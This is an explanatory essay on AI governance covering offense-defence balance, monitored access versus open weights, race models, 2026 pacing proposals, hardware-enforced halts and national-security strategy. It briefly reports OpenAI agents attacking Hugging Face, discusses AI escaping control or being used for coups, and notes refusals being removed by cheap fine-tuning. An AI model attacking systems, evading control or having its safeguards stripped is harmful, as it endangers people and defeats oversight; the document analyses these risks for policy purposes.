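In 2026 Herd debated these questions with a writer who goes by cousin_it. They exchanged drafts for about a month, revising in response to each other's points, and still disagreed when they published. Both would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence that obeys either a few people or everyone, but they disagree about which would be worse.

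Much of the disagreement is about whether defence can keep up with attack. Herd argues that if many people have AI that can invent weapons, defenders must be able to win in every kind of conflict, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. He doubts they could do so for long while technology keeps changing. Cousin_it replies that the defenders' technology advances too, so a weapon that could once have threatened the whole world may be manageable by the time a small group can build it. He argues that if someone designs a virus in a basement, another person's AI can design the cure, and that police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone and a security agency's AI can block a hacker's. He adds that the biggest weapons are the easiest to detect. He therefore expects large-scale terrorism to stay out of reach for small groups.

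Cousin_it's examples assume that defenders can act as fast as they can think. An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories still have to make it and people still have to take it while the disease spreads. Cyber-defence has a similar delay, because a software fix protects only those who install it. Herd's claim is also easier to defend, because one cheap and catastrophic weapon without a good defence is enough to make him right and cousin_it wrong. Such a weapon seems most likely to come from biology. A reader who rejected most of Herd's 2024 argument still named biology as the field closest to his picture of attackers with a large advantage.

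The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* also argues that offense-dominant weapons cost far less to use than to defend against, because defenders have to protect everything while an attacker can concentrate on whatever they have neglected. Releasing two diseases at once costs much less than preparing to handle two at once. A country could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on missile interceptors, and an enemy could put the bomb in a shipping container instead. The essay accepts that several partial measures together might largely solve the problem of ordinary engineered diseases, but not of stranger organisms against which antibiotics and monitoring would fail.

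Relying on states or companies with stronger AI to protect everyone else creates a further problem. Herd points out that whoever could reliably stop a terrorist who has AI could probably also crush a popular movement that has it, so weaker systems in public hands might not restrain them at all. Privately owned guns can make oppression harder even though they can't defeat an army, but he doubts that weaker AI could do the same against a superintelligence. Diffusion could therefore give the public enough AI for a few people to do terrible damage but too little for the rest to resist a government.

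A long reply to the essay on offense-dominant weapons instead welcomes weapons that let small groups harm powerful ones. It argues that ordinary people gained political power when a peasant could learn to shoot a knight, and that economic usefulness never protected anyone who lacked the power to threaten. On this view, taking every dangerous capability away from the public would leave it at the mercy of the state. This history may be partly right, but it gives little support to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a gun, a plague can't be aimed at a tyrant. It would mostly kill the people he rules, and he would probably have better shelter than they do.

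### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, without giving more power to a central authority. The title stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The proposal resembles Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but Buterin puts much more weight on who ends up controlling the protection.

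He illustrates it with a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket devices that can detect the new virus after a software update. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months. The measures only have to bring the average number of people each patient infects below one, so nobody has to catch the person who released the virus, if anyone did. Suppose that number starts at three and clean air halves it. If masks and isolation then prevent 40% of the remaining infections, it falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. Measures like these can therefore prevent a catastrophe without a high interception rate, even though none of them is close to 99% effective.

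The main weakness of relying on defences is the time needed to build them. Buterin reports that the most compelling criticism he received was that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would not leave enough time. His first answer is legal liability, and he is interested in extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, so that they have a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover all chips or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

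Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. If he is right, restrictions on AI would fail or have to reach into people's homes within a few years, and defences would have to be finished in the same period. Herd thinks defensive acceleration might work for a while but that, in the long run, only very intrusive surveillance could prevent superweapons. Such surveillance would recreate the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to avoid. He mentions, without much confidence, that several parties might run it jointly, using encryption and AI inspectors that answer security questions without revealing anything else.

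Buterin also objects to treating central authorities as the safe option, because he thinks the risk often comes from the centre. He thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence, and expects safety laws to exempt them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some support to his concern about the centre, since the agents came from one of the leading companies. Limiting AI to fewer holders would reduce the number of people who could misuse it, but would do little to prevent mistakes by the remaining holders.

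### Evidence from trials and developers

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps of work with viruses. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of the other group, or roughly four people against five. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been a moderate loss or a large gain.

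The trial counts against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn an untrained person into a competent virologist. It was too small to rule out useful help, and it did not test whether AI helps experts, who are already much closer to being able to cause harm. Models have also improved a lot since. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. These are the companies' own judgments about what their models could do, and they don't show how often people would try to misuse them.

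The evidence fits a moderate version of the objection. AI already seems able to help skilled attackers, particularly with cyberattacks, but nobody has shown that it gives ordinary people the means to devastate civilization. Someone who expects AI that can do so could reasonably want controls in place beforehand, because a published model can't be withdrawn after a disaster.

### Access through a monitored service

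People can use a technology without owning it. Bostrom suggests that governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Researchers would still get their DNA, and the companies could refuse dangerous requests.

AI companies can run a model on their own computers and let customers send it requests. The company can then check who its customers are, block certain requests, notice suspicious patterns, close accounts, and fix weaknesses in its safeguards for everyone at once. It can also vary access by customer, giving a hospital laboratory more help with biology than an anonymous user. OpenAI does something like this with Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has the full capabilities. The essay on offense-dominant weapons describes an imagined future version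 of this arrangement, in which anyone can ask superhuman AI medical researchers for new drugs but nobody can get them to design a weapon.

In the earlier model's terms, this separates the number of users from the number of holders. A million people might benefit from the AI while only a much smaller group of vetted users could access its most dangerous functions. The remaining users could still try to get past the safeguards, but the company would be monitoring them and could cut off their access.

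Open-weight release removes these controls. Users run the model on their own machines, so the developer can't see their requests or close their accounts. Users can also remove the model's refusals with further training. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of training could make an existing open model far more helpful with dangerous biology. If someone discovers a new danger a year after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is harder to reverse than a refusal, but users might supply the missing material themselves, and a sufficiently capable model might work some of it out.

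Monitored access has its own drawbacks. Many capabilities are useful for both attack and defence. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, so companies will turn away some legitimate researchers and admit some impostors. Monitoring also gives companies detailed records of what people ask, which a government may want to see. And a service can't protect its users from the company that runs it. An executive who wanted to seize power could switch off the safeguards for himself and cut off his opponents.

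For that reason, the approach works best alongside internal constraints that bind executives as well as customers. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar combination. The misuse objection is a strong argument against publishing the weights of the most dangerous future models, but a much weaker one against letting many people use them.

It leaves open how many companies should run such services. Competition would make it harder for any one company to cut off its opponents, but a customer refused by one could try another, so protection would be only as strong as the most careless provider's safeguards. Each additional provider would also have a copy of a dangerous model that someone could steal, and the thief would then have everything an open-weight release provides.

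## The objection that safety needs fewer developers and a strong authority

The number of companies also affects how carefully each one works. A company that tests a new model for three months may lose customers and investors to a rival that tests for three weeks, so it has a reason to test less. On this view, competition can make every company careless even if none of them is reckless. A company that slows down on its own falls behind, so only a body that can restrain every developer can end the race. Someone who accepts this reasoning will want few developers, perhaps only one, under a strong authority, and will regard attempts to spread AI capability or weaken central control as dangerous.

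*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains how a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, weakens safety work. Safety research widens the range of capabilities that developers can handle, and tests show when a model is about to leave that range and has to be held back. These tests are much less useful to a developer under too much competitive pressure to hold a model back, and competition also pulls people and AI systems away from safety research. Governments may behave in a similar way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

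Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the AI race to Boeing's development of the 737 Max. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died. The case supports the claim about racing, but the United States already had a powerful aviation regulator, which suggests that an authority also has to find out what companies are hiding.

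### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

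Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by D. The runner-up has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and its success is worth 1 − e to the runner-up, so this option is worth s(1 − e).
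- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. This option is worth about s − D, the probability that its own AI works.

The runner-up gains by overtaking if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently if s > D/e. The leader therefore does best with a safety level of D/e, the highest at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. Going lower would add risk for no benefit. The probability of disaster is 1 − D/e, or zero if D is at least e. With a lead of 0.3, the risk is 70% when e is 1 and 40% when e is 0.5.

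More teams make the lead smaller. The model draws each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and some maximum. With n teams, the capabilities divide that range into n + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the expected lead is the maximum divided by n + 1. The table uses a maximum of 0.9.

| Teams | Expected lead | Average risk of disaster, e = 1 | Average risk of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
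| 2 | 0.30 | 70% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 0.10 | 90% | 80% |

With two teams and e at 0.5, the average risk is 45% instead of 40% because the lead varies. Risk can't fall below zero however large the lead is, so large leads don't fully offset small ones.

The table supports the objection, since reducing five teams to two lowers the risk from 85% to 70%. But keeping all five and halving their enmity lowers it just as much. The percentages depend on invented units and don't measure the actual danger. In the model, every success is equally good for the world, even if the winner then makes himself dictator. With a single team there is no race, but a lone project could still be careless because of a political deadline or an overconfident director, which the model omits.

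### Making it less terrible to lose

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on aims or merging teams. Enmity also depends on what a winner could do to the losers. Developers who could be ruined or ruled by the winner have good reason to take almost any risk to avoid losing, but they have much less reason if laws, audits and shared control would stop the winner from doing either. Limits on AI leaders, which proponents of this objection treat as a distraction, could therefore slow the race.

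In a small extension of the model, sharing the gains lowers the risk because it narrows the gap between the winner's outcome and the loser's. Suppose success is worth 1 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser, which makes e 0.8. With a lead of 0.3, the risk is about 63%. Now suppose a binding rule transfers 0.3 from the winner to the loser, leaving them with 0.7 and 0.5. Then e falls to 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 0.29, and the leader can take full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same race model to study a similar arrangement, in which developers commit in advance to giving away part of any enormous profits.

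Rivals have to believe that the limits will still hold after somebody wins. If the owner of a superintelligence could break a promise with impunity, that promise would not make rivals less hostile. Foreign governments may also have little trust in another country's auditors.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result for two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race. If the states are nearly level and fear each other more than a catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe enough, each pauses out of self-interest. In some cases, both would prefer a joint pause but neither trusts the other to keep to it. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less fear of catastrophe it takes to make a joint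 pause stable. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The paper shows a pause could serve a state's interests, but whether it does depends on what that state's leaders believe about the danger.

### Whether rivals should know where they stand

The most surprising result of the 2013 model is that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 0.9, the risk is 70% if everyone knows everyone's capability but 55% if nobody knows even their own. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting safety will change the result, whereas a team that knows it is just behind can see exactly how much it has to cut. (When both enmity and the importance of capability are low, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing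 only its own capability, though complete ignorance is still safest.)

This seems to be a reason against making AI companies more open, but each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, while real companies can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and once the better of the two firms' systems gets ahead of it, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to break a tacit agreement to slow down.

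The two results are compatible. Information that arrives before a single irreversible decision can lead a team to gamble, whereas information that arrives continuously lets a team respond to cheating, so it can hold back without being exploited. AI companies have so far released new models every few months, which looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's setting, but the last months before a decisive breakthrough might look more like the older one.

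Fudenberg and Koh also qualify the claim that only an authority can end a race. If the risk of disaster is high enough, racing stops being a stable outcome and the firms restrain themselves. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. A government could then help by getting both firms to expect restraint. The firms race regardless of expectations only when the risk is low. In the model, however, the firms care only about their own lost profits and agree on how large the risk is. Someone would still have to stop a company that doubts the danger or would escape most of the damage.

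### One project or several

The simplest way to end a race between AI developers is to merge them. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) analysed what merging Western developers would do. Hadshar and Davidson later co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*.

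A merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is less clear. If the merged project moved faster, it might build a lead large enough to let it slow down, but China might also speed up in response. Bureaucracy and the loss of competition could slow the project instead, which would suit someone who wants more time for alignment but not someone who wants to beat China.

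Security is a stronger argument for merging AI developers, because spies would have fewer targets. The research organization RAND has found that companies may be unable to protect a model from a determined state without government help. But a government could help several companies, and a merged project might give as many people access to secrets as the separate companies did.

Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether centralization would be better overall. According to Forethought, which published their analysis, they tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would increase the risk of concentrated power. They would rather people work on improving whichever outcome the world ends up with, a single project or several, than campaign for centralization. That seems right given how uncertain they are, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide whether to centralize.

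*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer if the US government merges AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. The most important proposal is a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving a model more permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause, and development would stop at set checkpoints until the project showed that it was safe to continue. A dissenting employee could raise a concern anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve it. Internal auditors would check how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

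These safeguards would constrain a project director well but a president less, because the guards, the computers and most of the staff would belong to the executive branch. Hastings-Woodhouse does include an internal attempt to seize power among the emergencies the project should plan for, but the division making the plans would also be part of the project. If the director and the president worked together, employees might have to choose between the board's lawful order and orders from their own chain of command.

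Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that divide the work between countries:

- National regulators would require developers to report the largest training runs and eventually to get approval for them.
- An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that the national regulators met common standards.
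- An agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would bar countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips.
- The United States, its allies and private companies would build the most powerful AI together and gradually absorb the remaining projects.

The first three institutions would work with several competing developers. Only the joint project requires a merger, so a government that fears concentrated power could adopt the other three. A joint project would still be safer than a purely American one in an important respect, because a president who wanted to misuse the AI would have to get around allied governments as well as his own officials. How much safer depends on whether the allies held real vetoes and could run the systems themselves, or only had access to them in an American data centre.

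Belfield's plan depends on chips remaining scarce. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. He expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and as much power as a city of a million people. If developers learned to get the same results with far fewer chips, or to spread the training across many small sites, chip controls would be much less effective. He also says the institutions might take years or decades to build, which is a serious problem if AI improves as fast as it did in 2026.

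### How to enforce a halt

An international halt would leave nobody racing to superintelligence, but it would need the strongest enforcement of all these designs, because a country that secretly continued might gain a decisive advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about chips that can enforce rules on their own use, models the temptation to cheat. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning a race is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and any race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If inspectors catch a cheating state at once, its rival restarts immediately and each has about a 50% chance of winning. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, which is less than keeping the agreement. If nobody notices for months and the cheating state's chance of winning rises to 80%, cheating is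 worth 1.44, which is more. So the speed of detection can decide whether an agreement holds, even if the only penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing too.

Inspectors can't detect cheating from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed tests underground, where they couldn't. A data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Satellites could find a huge new data centre, but to learn what it was doing, somebody would have to go inside or its chips would have to report their activity.

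Belfield describes a way to do this without exposing company secrets. An auditor sends coded challenges to chips chosen at random, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This method would be harder to extend to a ban on dangerous research that needs only a modest number of chips.

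Once inspectors find a violation, someone has to act. An international agency could cut off the violator's supply of new chips, which would gradually weaken it but leave it with the chips it already had. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals in which the United States and China would deter each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. That would need no world authority, but a false alarm could start a war. Vitalik Buterin has suggested chips that shut down unless three international bodies renew their approval. These would work faster and without violence, but someone would have to install the mechanism years before a crisis, and states would have to trust that it had no hidden switch that favoured one side.

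### The 2026 attempts at coordination

On 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, but explicitly not a halt, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable swarm with similar goals could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He said developers should use an extra year or two to work on alignment. Under his proposal, companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries and their companies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with China.

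More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, also about pacing the frontier, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In the race model, that reasoning puts enmity close to its maximum.

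Critics objected to letting companies set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he discusses Amodei's comparison of evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. This supports the claim that safety needs a strong authority, but the authority he has in mind is a regulator with legal power, not a single developer.

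Competition law was also an obstacle, since agreements between rivals to restrict what they produce are legally suspect, and an agreement to slow down may be one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei wanted a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) shows that lawyers were still advising AI companies in November on how to limit the antitrust risk of such pacts. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would avoid most of this problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

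By December, the results were modest. Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, a voluntary White House accord had recommended similar steps to other companies, and the United States and China were setting up a hotline for AI incidents. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for the leading companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports the details. The law would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency would set capability thresholds that developers could not pass without corresponding improvements in safety, though Amodei proposed no values for them.

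Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and would wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research on future models. That wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, but the postponement is a larger sacrifice. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

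According to the same article, Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI also released new models that month, according to *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter. OpenAI published figures on how well its models had learned to predict text over time, proposed using this measure to track the pace of progress, and urged other companies to publish theirs. Releases alone don't show that anyone cut safety work. But three companies whose leaders had all endorsed slowing down were now doing quite different things, as we would expect from the objection when no authority sets a common rule.

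Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. This went much further than the slowdown that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for. Amodei rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build such AI first.

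### Several authorities instead of one

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the regulator is the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. An official with that power could stop a dangerous project, but could also stop a president's critics from using AI while exempting the president's friends.

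A government can divide this power. A legislature could set the thresholds, one agency could license training runs, another could inspect data centres, and courts could hear appeals. None of them would need to own or control a powerful AI. The power to forbid a training run is dangerous if officials use it selectively, but it is much less useful to a would-be dictator than control of the only leading project.

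How well the division works depends on how many agencies must agree to stop a training run. Suppose three agencies review each run, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous one and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one. If any agency can stop a run, 0.8% of dangerous runs get through, but the agencies also block 27% of safe runs. If two must agree, about 10% of dangerous runs get through, and the agencies block about 3% of safe ones. These figures assume the agencies make independent mistakes. Agencies that relied on the same test, or on the same company's account of its model, would often make the same mistakes.

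One workable compromise would let any agency order a short pause but require two agencies to extend it. A court could step in if an agency kept stopping one company for no good reason. This system would be slower than a single chief, but one agency could still order an emergency pause if a model were escaping. Delays would mostly affect permission to continue, where they do less harm.

The agencies must also not all answer to the same politician. If one president can dismiss the heads of all three, they are in effect a single authority. Legislators could appoint some of the members, and allied countries could run some of the inspections. American states could provide another check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to demand more, so that a captured federal agency couldn't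 remove all the rules.

Dividing authority works best against private companies, which can't easily defy an order to stop because they depend on courts, banks and electricity suppliers. It works less well against a government's own AI project, where the developers, the inspectors and the police who enforce the inspectors' orders may all answer to the same person.

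## The national-security objection

Many security strategists worry more about a foreign state than about their own leaders. They accept that a president or a chief executive could misuse AI, but they don't expect a rival state to wait while Americans audit their leaders. They argue that if the rival gains a decisive advantage, it will set the terms for everyone.

Supporters of this objection argue that an authoritarian government has no independent courts or opposition to make it limit its leaders' power, so any limits a democracy adopts will hold back only the democracy. They also argue that reviews and approvals take time that a democracy may need to stay ahead, and that sharing a system with more auditors, legislators and allies gives foreign spies more people to bribe or hack. Finally, they argue that in a crisis somebody has to make quick decisions that everyone else will carry out,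 which is hard if many people hold a veto.

Spies are an especially serious problem for AI because anyone who copies a model's weights gets what the developer spent a fortune to make. Spies can also target employees who know the training methods. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that in late 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. This is only an allegation, and Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, did not say that a foreign state was behind it. The accused man already worked at the company, so the case supports tighter internal security more than it supports keeping auditors out.

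### A state-led project

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that American companies were practically handing its secrets to China. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The companies might become contractors, like Boeing, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies would return to developing civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

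Part of his argument is that a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly stage a coup against the US government, and would not need employees' cooperation because AI would by then be doing most of their work. Americans keep nuclear weapons in check through one chain of command, with courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, rather than by letting many companies have their own arsenals. He pointed out that these institutions have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (He presumably had in mind OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.) He shares the fear of unchecked AI leaders, but his remedy is to put the government in charge of them.

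Aschenbrenner also doubted that ordinary regulation could keep up with events. He imagined officials using ambiguous alignment test results to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. In his view, a government project with a secure lead could give up some of that lead to work on safety, whereas competing companies would have to coordinate first.

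Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far held up less well than his technical ones. In the 2026 retrospective *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Dubach adds that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. The leading American companies were still in private hands at the end of 2026, though the prediction has until 2028 to come true.

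### Deterrence instead of a race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also treat superintelligence as a matter of national security, but they think a state-led race to build it would be a disaster. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI data company Scale AI. Their strategy has three parts:

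- **Deterrence:** states threaten to sabotage any rival project that makes a bid for dominance.
- **Nonproliferation:** states keep advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states.
- **Competitiveness:** a country builds up its own chip manufacturing, brings AI into its armed forces, and writes laws to govern AI agents.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the first part of its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. When one state is close to superintelligence, its rival has a reason to act before the project succeeds, because the rival would be in danger if the state lost control of the AI and at the state's mercy if it kept control. The rival could start by spying, then corrupt training runs, then attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Building the data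 centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and saboteurs could strike during construction. A state that understands this should expect a bid for dominance to fail, and so should not make one.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject the proposed Manhattan Project for superintelligence. China could watch the site by satellite, and many of the top researchers there would be Chinese nationals. The plan depends on China accepting permanent inferiority, or the risk that Americans would lose control of the AI, without trying to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect extreme escalation instead. They also think that a state that lets AI systems design their successors at full speed will lose control by default. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million,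 and they want officials to keep the risk of losing control of AI close to that limit.

The two strategies conflict most sharply over defending data centres. Aschenbrenner wants the government to protect them against sabotage and attack because he thinks the country needs a clear lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence works only if both sides remain vulnerable, so they want states to agree not to fortify data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They would also let rivals inspect the sites, perhaps using AI inspectors that reveal only whether a site is following the rules. If they are right, a secret project is the kind most likely to provoke an attack, so secrecy doesn't always serve national security.

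Both strategies would still keep the most dangerous models from the public and protect weights from theft by rogue states. Neither relies on each side restraining its own leaders. Deterrence also restrains a ruler's actions abroad much more than at home. A government could use AI far below superintelligence to watch and police its own citizens, and foreign states would have little reason to bomb its data centres over that.

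### What a lead is worth, and what constraints cost

The objection holds only if a lead in AI matters, constraints on leaders reduce that lead, and the reduction does more harm than the constraints prevent. People often argue for the first of these claims and assume the other two.

The evidence that a lead matters consists mostly of models and analogies. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. A strategic monopoly might require finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or shooting down every missile, and nobody has shown that AI can do either. The evidence that a lead helps with hacking is stronger, because the newest models are much better at it than those of a year earlier. History gives less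 reason to expect a lead to be decisive. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and still couldn't dictate to the Soviet Union, although it had few bombs and didn't want another war.

If automated research makes growth accelerate, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it did with the bomb. Aschenbrenner makes this kind of forecast when he claims that a lead of months might decide a war. But if deterrence works as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, rivals will sabotage a large lead before it becomes decisive, and small differences in speed will matter less.

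Whether a constraint reduces a lead depends on the constraint. Publishing a model's weights does, because the rival gets a copy. Waiting periods also cause delays. If Anthropic built four leading models a year, its 14-day waits would total 56 days, but it would lose less time than that because researchers could keep working with the older model.

However, that wait is a precaution against misaligned AI. The measures aimed at leaders are mostly logs, audits and second signatures, and the claim that adopting them would mean losing a race is largely unsupported. Some of them would help protect the lead, so a government worried about espionage should want them anyway. An audit for secret loyalties could catch one planted by a foreign agent as well as one that served the chief executive. A rule that nobody can act alone to copy the weights stops a spy with a stolen password as well as a disloyal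 director.

The remaining claim, that any lost lead outweighs the protection, requires comparing the risk of falling behind with the risk of a power grab at home, which strategists seldom do. Suppose a democracy has an 80% chance of staying ahead of an authoritarian rival if nobody constrains its leaders, and a 10% chance that those leaders will seize lasting power if it does stay ahead. Its chance of avoiding both outcomes is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If constraints halve the domestic risk to 5%, they are worth having as long as they reduce the chance of staying ahead by no more than about four percentage points, to 76% (0.72 ÷ 0.95).

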